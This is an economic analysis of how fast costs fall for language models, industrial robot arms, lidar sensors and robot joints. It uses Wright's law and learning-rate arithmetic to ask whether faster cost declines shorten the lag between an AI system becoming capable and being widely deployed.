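# Do cost declines in robots and language models predict how soon each is deployed?

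## Learning rates, price declines and the lag before deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can often do a job long before employers use them for much of it. Cost accounts for part of the delay, and it falls at very different speeds for different kinds of AI. The price of a fixed level of ability in language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and respond in text) has dropped several-fold a year. Robots and their sensors and motors have mostly become cheaper by between a few per cent and 50 per cent a year. If faster-falling costs shorten the wait between capability and use, AI should spread through office work well before it spreads through factories, streets and homes.

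Digital AI takes in and produces data, so a new copy needs computing power but no new machine at the place of work. Embodied AI acts through a physical machine, such as a robot or a driverless car. Their cost declines are hard to compare because engineers usually report how much hardware costs fall with each doubling of output, while AI researchers report how much language model prices fall each year.

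### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

C = aX^(−b)

where C is the cost of one unit, X is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Each doubling therefore takes off the same fraction, the learning rate:

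L = 1 − 2^(−b)

Economists call the relationship Wright's law or the experience curve. An exponent b of about 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, which became the conventional figure after early studies of aircraft factories. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) attribute that figure to a biased sample in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, and their own estimates for 51 products range well above and below it.

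Wright had little data, with one series covering fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40 (Mishina, *Learning by New Experiences*). According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, military planners had already worked with the idea for at least a decade, and Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. He offered more mundane explanations: workers became more proficient, fewer changes interrupted them, machine setup time was spread over more airplanes, and better tooling let the factory employ less skilled labour. Mishina notes that Adam Smith gave almost the same list in 1776 to explain the output of a pin factory, but credited the scale of production rather than accumulated experience.

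Mishina studied Boeing's wartime plant in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. The five aircraft it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. A power curve fitted to the monthly data has an exponent of 0.472, which means labour hours fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses that Wright's original law covers only better manufacture of a fixed design, not improvement through new designs. The B-17 fits the law's scope because Boeing froze the basic design early in the war. Language models do not fit it well. Their fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score, can drop overnight when a developer releases a smaller model of a new design.

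### From a fall per doubling to a fall per year

A learning rate contains no clock. To turn it into an annual price decline one has to know how fast output accumulates. If cumulative production doubles every D years, then

annual decline = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/D)

If the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7% a year, because 0.8^(1/3) is 0.928. At the same learning rate, cost falls by 36% a year if production doubles every six months and by 2% a year if it doubles every ten years.

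For a product with a 20% learning rate to match another product's tenfold price fall in one year, its cumulative output would have to double about 10.3 times, since 0.8^10.3 ≈ 0.1. By December the industry would have made nearly 1,300 times as many units as it had made by January. No factory sustains that growth for long. If cumulative output doubled every three years, the same price fall would take 31 years.

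Historical data show how badly the two measures can disagree. The figures below follow from parameters that Lafond and colleagues estimated.

| Product | Fall per doubling | Years per doubling of cumulative output | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoprene rubber | 63% | 46 | 2% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 7.5 | 2% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Laser diodes | 17% | 0.8 | 25% |
| DRAM memory chips | 38% | 1.1 | 36% |

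Laser diodes have a lower learning rate than solar modules and yet became cheaper more than twice as fast, because the industry doubled its cumulative output every ten months. Neoprene rubber has by far the highest learning rate of the five and one of the slowest yearly declines. (Its learning rate is also the least trustworthy. Lafond and colleagues had to guess how much of each product existed before their data begin, and for slow-growing products the guess pushes the learning rate up. They also estimated the yearly declines separately, so the columns agree with the formula only roughly; for laser diodes it would give 20% a year.)

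A robot learning rate of, say, 20% therefore can't be compared directly with a 90% yearly fall in the price of a token (the fragment of text by which language-model providers charge). The first is a decline per doubling of cumulative production, and converting it to a yearly decline requires knowing how fast production accumulates. Converting the token figure to a learning rate requires knowing how much cumulative use grew that year. If the price falls tenfold while cumulative use grows tenfold, the implied learning rate is 50%. If use grows a hundredfold, the rate is 29%, close to that of the B-17. A language model could thus have an unremarkable learning rate and still fall in price faster each year than any machine tool. Estimating waiting times requires yearly declines, so learning rates have to be converted from doublings to years.

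### Three dates and the time to break-even

The deployment lag is the time between a system's capability date and its deployment date. The capability date is when the system first does a task as reliably as a competent person, at any price. The deployment date is when it does a stated share of the task's real volume. The share must be stated because going from 1% to 50% of a market can take decades. The break-even date is when the full cost of having the system do the task falls below the cost of having a person do it.

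The deployment lag matters for forecasts of AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it. Capability takeoff is the change in what AI systems can do, and impact takeoff is the change in their effect on the world. If the lag is long, impact could trail capability. If the lag also differs between digital and embodied AI, the delay could vary across parts of the economy.

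Cost declines bear directly on only one stretch of the lag, the one that ends at break-even. Let C₀ be what the system costs on the capability date and H what a person costs for the same work. If the system's cost falls at a continuous rate r, it stands at C₀e^(−rt) after t years, and setting this equal to H gives

time to break-even = ln(C₀ / H) / r

The continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − annual decline). A decline of 7.2% a year gives an r of 0.074, and a tenfold fall each year gives an r of 2.3.

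A system that starts out ten times as expensive as a person breaks even after 31 years at the slower rate of decline and after one year at the faster. If it starts at twice the cost of a person, it breaks even after a little over nine years or under four months. The wait is proportional to the logarithm of the starting cost ratio, so a system that starts a hundred times as expensive as a person takes only twice as long to break even as one that starts ten times as expensive. The wait is inversely proportional to the rate of decline, r, so halving r doubles the wait. On this arithmetic alone, the expectation that cheap computation shortens the wait looks very strong.

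However, the calculation is sensitive to the starting price and to wage growth. If the system already costs less than a person on the capability date, the wait for break-even is zero, however fast the price falls afterwards. If wages rise at a continuous rate g, the denominator becomes r + g, and wage growth of 2% a year cuts the 31-year wait to about 24 years.

A more serious difficulty is that the price of the fastest-improving component is a poor guide to the full cost of a job, which also includes installation, supervision, insurance and checking the output. These other costs fall slowly or not at all. Suppose a system costs twice as much as a person, and that part of its cost, equal to 80% of the person's cost, does not fall. The rest must then fall sixfold to break even, which takes 2.6 times as long as the simple formula gives, at any rate of decline. If the part that does not fall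 exceeds the person's cost, the system never breaks even, even if the machine or the tokens become free. Solar power has seen a similarly uneven decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point out that the other costs of a solar installation have not dropped as fast as the cost of the modules.

The formula does not apply after break-even. Employers still have to learn about the system, trust it, rearrange work around it, get any legally required permission and wait for old equipment to wear out. If these steps, or the costs that are slow to fall, account for most of the lag, a steep price decline will predict little about deployment. Measured rates of decline can be used to test the formula only in cases where all three dates are known at least roughly.

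### How well experience curves forecast

The crossing-time formula assumes that a past rate of decline will continue. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the broadest early test of such assumptions in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They gathered yearly data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over spans of 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted six competing formulas to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

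Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output, forecast costs best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output, was a close second. A formula based on current annual output did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience adds some predictive information. A formula that combined time with cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Among the remaining formulas, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

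The engineer Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Wright's law and Moore's law perform almost equally well. When cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling of output gives the same curve as a constant percentage fall per year. Nagy and colleagues found that output grew in roughly this way for almost every technology they studied. Lafond and colleagues added that the two laws are hard to separate because cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps in yearly production until it looks much like the passage of time. In their tests on 51 products, Wright's law again outperformed the time trend only slightly. The tests also favored Wright's law, because they used the true figures for later production, which a forecaster would have to guess.

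An annual rate of decline forecasts costs nearly as well as an experience curve, provided that production keeps growing as before. It is convenient for estimating waiting times because it doesn't require a count of units produced, which hardly exists for language models. Nagy and colleagues also found that the costs of information technologies follow the same kind of curve as those of chemicals and energy technologies but fall faster. Nothing in their data suggests that digital products need a different formula.

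Long-range price forecasts can have wide error ranges, even for one of the best-documented technologies. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast the price of household solar electricity. Their central estimate for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range was nearly 30 times the bottom.

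Farmer and Lafond studied how such errors grow, and found that technologies with faster-falling costs are also less predictable from year to year. The typical yearly deviation, in logarithms, is about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of decline. For a system that is again ten times too expensive, with ten years of past data, the slow decline of 7.2% a year gives a 31-year wait with a standard error of about 12 years. A decline of about 39% a year, as with transistors, gives a wait of 4.6 years with a standard error of about two. The calculation ignores the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, which widens both errors. A rapid decline therefore makes the future price harder to predict but reduces the error, in years, of the predicted break-even date.

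These results make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and set aside 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including maize, crude oil and nuclear electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a trend, and the cost of nuclear power in the United States rose two- or threefold over a period in which solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper. Most of the series in these databases come from earlier publications on experience curves, by researchers who had reason to pick products that were getting cheaper. For a new kind of robot with three or four years of price data, the first uncertainty is whether its cost will fall, as it did for solar modules, or not, as with nuclear plants. The reported forecast errors don't include that uncertainty.

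### Whether production causes the fall

Wright's law could hold because making more units lowers the cost, or because cost falls for other reasons while output happens to grow. Which explanation is correct makes a large difference to whether subsidies or early orders would bring break-even forward.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain that ordinary data can hardly show whether producing more lowers costs. Falling costs also raise production, because lower prices attract buyers. Progress from outside the industry, such as new materials or general knowledge, can lower costs too. Adding a time trend to the regression does not solve this second problem, because cumulative output behaves so much like a time trend that the regression cannot separate their effects.

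American war production between 1940 and 1945 came close to an experiment that separates the effects of production experience and time on costs. Military need rather than price drove demand, and output soared and then shrank, so experience did not grow steadily with time as it usually does. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, climbed to 400 vehicles by September 1943 and collapsed by the following spring, while the labour needed per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity, unit costs for more than 500 military products and indices of contract prices. They attributed 33% of the cost decline in the productivity data to the passage of time alone, compared with 60% in the unit costs and 54% in the contract prices. They conclude that experience and progress independent of that experience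 contributed about equally.

The evidence that experience lowers costs is good but not uniform. Letting each category of contract follow its own time trend made the effect of experience on contract prices vanish, though the margins of error were too wide to rule it out. Products also differed greatly in how far experience lowered their costs. In Mishina's data, labour per aircraft at Boeing's B-17 plant rose from 15,316 hours to 21,357 between August and December 1944, as the plant cut production. Experience was still accumulating, so a law that depends on cumulative output alone would have predicted a further fall. Wartime factories also mass-produced fixed designs, whereas most experience curves of interest today span many successive designs. The study also has no product-level figures for research spending.

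An even split is therefore a rough working assumption. In the earlier example, a product's price falls 7.2% a year while output doubles every three years. If production caused the whole decline, halting production would freeze the price. If half the decline comes from elsewhere, the price would keep falling by a little under 4% a year without production, and a doubling of cumulative output would lower it by about 11% instead of 20%. Early orders would still lower the price, but by only about half as much as the learning curve seems to imply. Costs can even fall before a product has any market. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved substantially with almost no commercial production.

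To the extent that production does cause the decline, high costs can slow their own reduction in embodied AI. A robot that costs more than the worker it would replace finds few buyers, so its maker gains experience slowly and the cost stays high. This is easier to overcome when few robots have been built, because each doubling of cumulative production then requires fewer additional units. At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings would cut the cost by almost 90%. A maker that has built 1,000 robots would complete them at about a million, while an industry that has already built a million would need to reach about a billion. Young robot industries can therefore have steeper yearly cost declines than mature ones with the same learning rate, but an early decline should not be expected to last once each doubling requires many more units.

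## Industrial robot arms

An industrial robot arm is a reprogrammable machine with three or more axes of movement that welds, lifts, paints or assembles things in a factory. Factories have used arms for more than sixty years, and arms have the longest price record of any kind of robot. The record is weaker than its length suggests, because the best-known price series comes from an investment firm that has not published the underlying data.

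### What an arm costs

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite that series in support of a growth model. They give an average price of more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, in 2015 dollars, a fall of about 5% a year that they say is slowing considerably. Their source is a 2021 article by ARK Invest, an American investment manager, so the 2025 price must be a forecast.

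Sales figures suggest that the forecast was roughly right. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, valued robot installations at a record $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, according to Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026). If both figures refer to the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000, or roughly $23,000 in 2015 dollars, adjusted for US consumer price inflation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a price range of $20,000 to $150,000 for what appear to be robots of this type.

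ARK's *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) estimated a learning rate of about 50% and forecast that an arm would cost less than $11,000 by 2025. Korus called Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) forecast of roughly $24,000 far too conservative. BCG thought the cost of materials would eventually stop the decline, but Korus thought 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75%. According to the federation's figures, BCG's forecast was almost exactly right, and the actual price was about twice what ARK had forecast.

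ARK sells funds that invest in new technologies, so it has a commercial interest in reporting steep cost declines. It also does not show the prices and production counts behind its learning rate. In a note to a later, separate robot analysis, ARK Invest (2024) says only that underlying data "may be provided upon request". ARK has also inferred a cost trend from only two robots. *ARK Disrupt Issue 169* compared a two-armed robot that sold for $25,000 in 2012 with a $5,000 design from a university laboratory, and inferred that robot costs were falling by 20% a year if the laboratory could scale up production.

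### Counting the doublings

ARK's learning rate and its figure for the thirty-year price fall are consistent only if the industry grew slowly. At a learning rate of 50%, a fivefold fall in price takes 2.3 doublings of cumulative output, or one every 13 years. The number of working robots has lately grown much faster, more than doubling in seven years to reach five million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). This count leaves out scrapped robots, but when an industry grows steadily, the number of working robots doubles about as fast as cumulative installations.

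If cumulative output had doubled every seven years, it would have doubled just over four times between 1995 and 2025, and a 50% learning rate would have cut the price to about $5,000. Growth was probably slower in the early years, since Korus describes demand accelerating twice after 2000. Three doublings in thirty years would imply a learning rate of 42%, and four would imply 33%. Both are well above the conventional 20% from aircraft factories. Each doubling cut the price substantially, but arms became cheaper slowly because the industry took most of a decade to double its cumulative output.

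Prices fell less during the most recent doubling of the robot stock. ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Decline* (2017), the first version of Korus's article, describes the drop to $11,000 as a fall of roughly 65%, which implies a starting price of about $31,000. The 2019 update gives a fall of 50–60%, which implies a starting price between $22,000 and $28,000. Compared with these starting prices, the actual price of about $23,000 was between zero and about 25% lower.

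Weak sales explain only part of ARK's error. Korus assumed that factories would buy 3.4 million robots in 2025, up from about 380,000 in 2017. They installed 603,000, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). Fewer sales meant fewer doublings, but even one doubling at a 50% learning rate should have cut the price to between $11,000 and $16,000, so that rate was also too high, at least for these years.

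### Better robots for the same money

The average price of a robot arm is not adjusted for improvements in what the arm can do. A fair comparison with the fixed-capability price of language models needs a robot price that also holds performance constant.

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) examines robot use in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robohub's column on this research, *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, reports that quality-adjusted robot prices fell by around 80% over that period. That is about 11% a year, twice the long-run rate of decline in the unadjusted price.

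Harold Sirkin of BCG gave a steeper figure in 2015, saying that a robot able to perform certain repetitive tasks cost about a tenth as much as it had more than ten years before (Carrier Management, 2015). That would be a decline of up to 20% a year for a fixed level of ability. However, Sirkin was speaking loosely about unnamed tasks, so his figure deserves less weight than a price index.

Quality gains seem to have slowed since then. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, examined Japanese data from 1990 to 2018. They divided sales by units sold for each combination of industry and application to get prices unadjusted for quality. They then divided an index of those prices by the Bank of Japan's robot price index, which is meant to hold quality fixed. The ratio measures quality because, if the unadjusted price stays level while the quality-adjusted price falls,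 robots must be improving.

Quality per robot rose or levelled off in the 2000s and mostly declined in the 2010s. Quality growth was around 3 percentage points a year lower in the second decade under several ways of averaging the prices. Fujiwara and colleagues point out that a shift in the mix of products can lower average quality even when no individual robot gets worse, and that they do not know exactly how the Bank of Japan makes its adjustment. Still, the result is evidence that the slower fall in arm prices does not conceal faster progress in performance, at least in Japan.

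### The arm and the installed system

To put an arm to work, the buyer also needs a gripper or a welding gun, fences or sensors to keep people safe, a program for each job, and engineers to fit the arm into the production line. ARK left installation and integration out of its price forecast, but expected them to become cheaper too, because robots would need little or no human programming and could work outside safety cages.

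The additions appear to account for much more of a complete system's hourly cost than the arm does. In 2015 BCG estimated that a "generic" system, flexible enough for many types of work, cost around $28 an hour. If its arm costs $31,000 and works two shifts a day for ten years, or about 40,000 hours, the arm's purchase price comes to less than 80 cents an hour. Even at half as many hours, the arm would account for only about 6% of the system's cost.

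Spot welding, in which a robot joins metal sheets at a series of points, is a simpler and more standard job. A spot-welding robot in the American car industry costs $8 an hour, compared with $25 for a worker, according to Carrier Management. The arm accounts for a larger share of the cost here, but on the same assumptions even a $150,000 arm would account for less than half of the $8.

BCG forecast that the cost of a complete spot-welding system would fall by 22% between 2015 and 2025, or about 2.5% a year, which is half the long-run rate for arms. It projected a faster decline for generic systems, of at least 6.5% a year, to below $20 an hour by 2020. BCG also suggested that welding could cost as little as $2 an hour within 15 years, counting improvements in the robot's performance, so most of the expected saving in welding came from robots doing more work per hour.

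There is little evidence on how these costs changed afterwards. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body with an interest in saying that costs are falling, wrote in 2026 that easier programming and system integration were reducing deployment costs. It gave no figures, so the claim is of little use for estimating a rate of decline.

BCG's research also found that companies tend to start considering replacing workers only once a robot system is 15% cheaper than a person. If system costs fall by 5% a year, reaching that threshold takes about three years after break-even. At the 2.5% annual decline forecast for welding systems, it takes about six and a half years.

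### From one car plant to five million robots

General Motors began using the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it handled hot metal castings. By 2024 factories around the world had 4,664,000 robots in use, and by 2025 nearly 5.1 million. Installations in 2025 exceeded the 575,000 that the International Federation of Robotics had forecast a year earlier. The federation now expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

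Carmakers dominated the market for a long time. According to Rzeczpospolita, their share of new robots fell from 38% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, while the share of general industry, which includes metalworking and machinery, rose from 26% to 53%. In the United States, the car industry is still the largest buyer, with 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

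China accounts for 59% of new installations worldwide, and its electronics industry has overtaken its car industry in new installations. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports 96,400 new robots for electrical and electronics firms in 2025, 78,900 for carmakers and 78,700 for the metal and machinery industry. Robots are still scarce relative to workers, with a world average of 152 per 10,000 employees, compared with 469 in Germany (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

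Lower prices helped robot arms spread. *Robots and Employment*, a study of Japan, compares industries that faced different price declines because they used different kinds of robot. Welding robots, for example, fell in price more than assembly robots. The study finds that a 1% drop in price raised robot adoption by 1.54%. If that response holds elsewhere, a price decline of 5% a year would raise adoption by about 8% a year. The world's stock of robots has grown by about 10% a year since 2018, although arm prices seem to have fallen by less than 5% a year, so something other than the price of the arm must account for much of the recent growth. Buyers responded less strongly before 2000, when lower prices shrank the total value of the robot market, according to Korus.

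The dates depend heavily on the task. For unloading castings, 1961 can serve as the capability date. For spot welding in American car plants, break-even can be estimated by working backwards from 2015 costs of $8 an hour for a robot and $25 for a worker. If wages grew by 2% a year, break-even came around 1990 if system costs fell by 2.5% a year, or around 2000 if they fell by 5%. Carmakers were already welding with robots before then, so these dates are probably too late for the most suitable jobs. For generic systems, BCG's forecast implied break-even at about 2020.

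The deployment date here is the year when robots did 10% of the factory tasks that machines could do. BCG estimated that robots had reached this share in 2015 and would reach 25% within ten years, according to Gardner Business Media's *Study*. The 2015 date is 54 years after the first robot, in 1961. That gap overstates the wait for any single task, since machines couldn't do many of the tasks BCG counted until long after 1961. But in car welding, robots reached break-even at least 15 years before they did 10% of the automatable tasks across manufacturing, and by 2015 they were far cheaper than workers.

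| Measure | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual price decline, arm | About 5% | 1995–2025, Kording and Marinescu; final years forecast |
| Annual price decline, adjusted for quality | About 11% | 1993–2007, column on Graetz and Michaels |
| Annual cost decline, spot-welding system | About 2.5% | 2015–2025, BCG forecast reported by Carrier Management |
| Learning rate, arm | 33–42% over thirty years; 0–25% recently | Robot stock used in place of cumulative output; Korus gives 50% |
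| Capability date | 1961 | Unloading castings |
| Break-even date | About 1990–2000 | Spot welding in US car plants, calculated backwards |
| Break-even date | About 2020 | Generic systems, BCG forecast |
| Deployment date | About 2015 | 10% of automatable factory tasks |
| Deployment lag | Up to 54 years | From the first robot to the 10% share |

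## Lidar sensors and robot joints

A robot is made of parts whose prices fall at very different rates. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, has become several hundred times cheaper since the early driverless-car projects, and the largest lidar maker's revenue per sensor halved every year between 2022 and 2025. There is no comparable price record for the joints that move a robot's limbs, but the little evidence available suggests their prices are falling more slowly.

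### How lidar works and what made it cheaper

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times the reflection. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving it. A pulse that bounces off a car 200 metres away returns after 1.3 millionths of a second. To place that car to within 3 centimetres, the sensor has to measure the time to within 0.2 billionths of a second. Repeating the measurement in many directions, up to millions of times a second, produces a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.

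Lidar designs differ mainly in how they point the laser. China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025), which the Chinese lidar maker Hesai commissioned for its Hong Kong stock listing, describes three designs. Early lidars stacked lasers and detectors vertically, and a motor spun the whole stack through 360 degrees. They gave a detailed view in every direction but were large and expensive. In the lidars that carmakers now fit to mass-produced cars, the lasers and detectors stay still and a moving mirror sweeps the beams across the road. Some newer models have no moving parts, but they generally have a short range and cover a car's blind spots.

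A spinning lidar with 64 beams needs 64 lasers, each with a detector and driving circuits, and someone has to align them. Hesai also moved much of this circuitry onto custom chips. Chip factories make many copies of a circuit at once, so extra laser channels no longer require proportionally more assembly work. Hesai's AT128 lidar uses such chips to control 128 laser channels at a lower cost than older designs, according to company text that Intrinio reproduces. In late 2025, Hesai launched a chip that combines three of the remaining control components. The company has also automated all its key manufacturing steps, according to SMM's *LiDAR solution provider Hesai goes public in Hong Kong*.

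### From $75,000 to $200

The American company Velodyne reportedly charged about $75,000 for its early spinning lidars in the late 2000s. Hesai's ATX, a car lidar in production since January 2025, reportedly sells for about $200. That price is credible because Hesai's lidar product revenue averaged $199 per unit across all models, including expensive ones, in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

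The unadjusted price fell 375-fold in about 18 years, or 28% a year. But the two products aren't equivalent, because Velodyne's sensor covered the full circle around the car, while the ATX covers a 120-degree field in front of it. Bamboo Works' *Hesai hits 2025 profit target one quarter ahead of schedule* puts the cost of the three to six lidars expected in a more automated car at about $500 to $1,000. On that basis, the price of an all-round view fell 75- to 150-fold, or 21–24% a year. Accounting for gains in range and resolution as well would make the decline steeper.

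### Hesai's learning rate

The table shows the recent fall in more detail. It gives Hesai's revenue and cost of sales per lidar shipped each year, using the financial figures in its *2025 Annual Report*. Shipment figures come from Hesai (2026) for 2024 and 2025, Hesai (2024) for 2023, and Telematics Wire's *Hesai group releases 2023 financial results* for 2022. The running total starts from the 103,000 lidars that Hesai had shipped by the end of 2022, according to Renaissance Capital's *Chinese lidar developer Hesai Group files for a $100 million US IPO*.

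| Period | Lidars shipped | Running total | Revenue per lidar (yuan) | Cost of sales per lidar (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80,462 | 103,000 | 14,950 | 9,080 |
| 2023 | 222,116 | 325,000 | 8,450 | 5,470 |
| 2024 | 501,889 | 827,000 | 4,140 | 2,380 |
| 2025 | 1,620,406 | 2,447,000 | 1,870 | 1,090 |
| January–September 2026 | 1,829,671 | 4,277,000 | 1,350 | not comparable |

(The 2026 revenue excludes robot joints and 3D scanning, which Hesai began selling that year. Separating them out for the second quarter relies on a growth rate from IT之家's *禾赛科技 2026 财年第三季度归母净利润 8079 万元，同比增长 13.7%* (2026), a partly machine-written article.)

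Between 2022 and 2025, revenue per lidar fell eightfold, or 50% a year. Cumulative shipments grew almost 24-fold, which is about 4.6 doublings. The learning rate is therefore 1 − (1/8)^(1/4.6), or about 37%.

Robot arms have a similar learning rate, but their prices fell far more slowly. Most of the difference comes from how fast output grew. Hesai doubled its cumulative output every eight months, which would have cut its prices by 29% a year even at a learning rate of 20%.

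### How much of the fall is real

Revenue per unit is not the same as price, and several things could make the learning rate look too high. Revenue from services has little effect. It was 111 million yuan in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, and excluding it changes the fall in revenue per unit between those years from 55% to 53%.

The change in product mix matters more. In 2022 almost a quarter of Hesai's lidars went to driverless vehicles and other uses outside ordinary cars, and many of these were expensive spinning models. Lidars for ordinary cars made up 88% of shipments in 2023 and 85% in 2025. Starting the calculation in 2023 gives a learning rate of 40%, so the early shift towards ordinary cars does not explain the high figure. This does not correct for a change within the remaining 12–15%, which came to include cheap short-range sensors for lawn mowers and small robots as well as expensive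 ones for robotaxis.

Among the car lidars, the ATX replaced the AT128, which sold for several times as much. Dolphin Research's *Hesai 4Q25 First Take* (2026) estimates that the ATX grew from 70% of the lidars Hesai sold in the third quarter of 2025 to about 80% in the fourth, while the average price fell by 13%. If Hesai's other lidars sold for two to three times the price of the ATX, this shift alone would have lowered the average by 8–13%. Dolphin Research also cites cheaper robot lidars and discounts for large customers. He, Tao and colleagues, in *稳健的第三季度业绩;业务发展势头仍然强劲*, likewise attribute most of the third quarter's 10% fall to the ATX.

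For predicting deployment, it is more useful to count this replacement as a price decline, because a carmaker that needs a long-range sensor behind the windscreen or on the roof can now buy one for much less. This is also closer to how researchers track language-model prices at a fixed level of capability. However, the replacement does not show that Hesai learned to build the AT128 more cheaply, which Wright's original law would require.

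Hesai's cost of sales per lidar fell about as fast as its revenue per lidar, so discounts and competition do not explain the three-year decline in prices. Its gross margin was slightly higher in 2025 (42%) than in 2022 (39%), and the learning rate calculated from costs is also 37%. Competition was certainly strong, and price cuts may explain individual quarters. RoboSense's *2023 Annual Report* gives sales of about 243,000 car lidars in 2023, more than Hesai's 195,000, at a gross margin of only 8.4%.

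A larger problem is that one company's output is a poor measure of the industry's experience. Hesai had only 17% of global lidar revenue in 2024, according to China Insights Consultancy, and it could learn from rivals and suppliers. If the industry's cumulative output grew more slowly than Hesai's, the industry's learning rate was higher than 37%. Some of the gain also came from advances in lasers and chips that had little to do with lidar production.

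The decline has slowed in 2026. Lidar product revenue per unit was about 1,330 yuan in the third quarter, 25% less than a year earlier. Cumulative shipments grew by a factor of 2.4 over that year, which gives a learning rate of about 21%. Revenue per unit rose slightly between the second and third quarters. One year is too short to establish a new trend, but the slowdown is a reason not to assume that the 50% annual decline will continue.

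Growth is slowing too. Hesai planned to ship 3 to 3.5 million lidars in 2026 and had shipped 1.83 million by the end of September. *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) reports that Hesai's chief financial officer blamed a weak car market, in which several customers cut their own sales targets. At the third-quarter pace, cumulative shipments will take about a year and a half to double again. Prices would then fall about 27% a year at the earlier learning rate, or 15% at the latest one.

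### What a robot joint contains

An actuator drives each of a robot's joints. It usually contains an electric motor, which works best when it turns quickly with little torque (turning force). A shoulder or knee needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque, so a set of gears called a reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. For example, if a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre, a joint connected to it through a 100:1 reducer would turn 30 times a minute with a torque of 100 newton-metres, ignoring friction. That is enough to hold about 10 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm, ignoring the arm's own weight.

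Some joints need a straight push instead of a rotation, rather like a muscle pulling on a bone. A planetary roller screw provides it. Small threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a surrounding nut, and as the screw turns, the nut moves along it. The force is

F = 2πητ / l

where τ is the motor's torque, l is the distance the nut moves in one turn and η is the share of the energy not lost to friction. With a torque of 1 newton-metre, a travel of 5 millimetres per turn and an efficiency of 80%, the screw pushes with about 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. The rollers share the load across many points of contact, which allows a small screw to withstand large forces.

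The other parts measure movement and force. An encoder tracks the angle of the shaft so the controller can correct the motor when the joint is in the wrong place. A six-axis force sensor, often in the wrist or ankle, measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes, typically by detecting tiny changes in the shape of a piece of metal. A robot needs this information to grip an egg without breaking it or to keep its balance on uneven ground.

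### Why precision keeps joints expensive

Small errors in a joint become larger ones at the end of a limb. If a shoulder has 0.1 degrees of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by more than a millimetre, and play in the elbow and wrist adds to that. Gear teeth and screw threads therefore need accurate shapes and must be hard enough to keep them through millions of movements. Grinding hardened steel is slow and requires expensive machines. Force sensors need individual calibration because small differences in the metal change their readings.

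Lidar makers avoided much of this kind of work by replacing separate parts with chips. Joint makers can put the motor's controls on a chip, but the gears, screws and bearings still have to carry the load. Stronger materials or better designs can shrink these parts only so much. Larger factories can spread the cost of machines over more units and waste less metal, but a limited supply of precision reducers can keep prices high when demand grows quickly.

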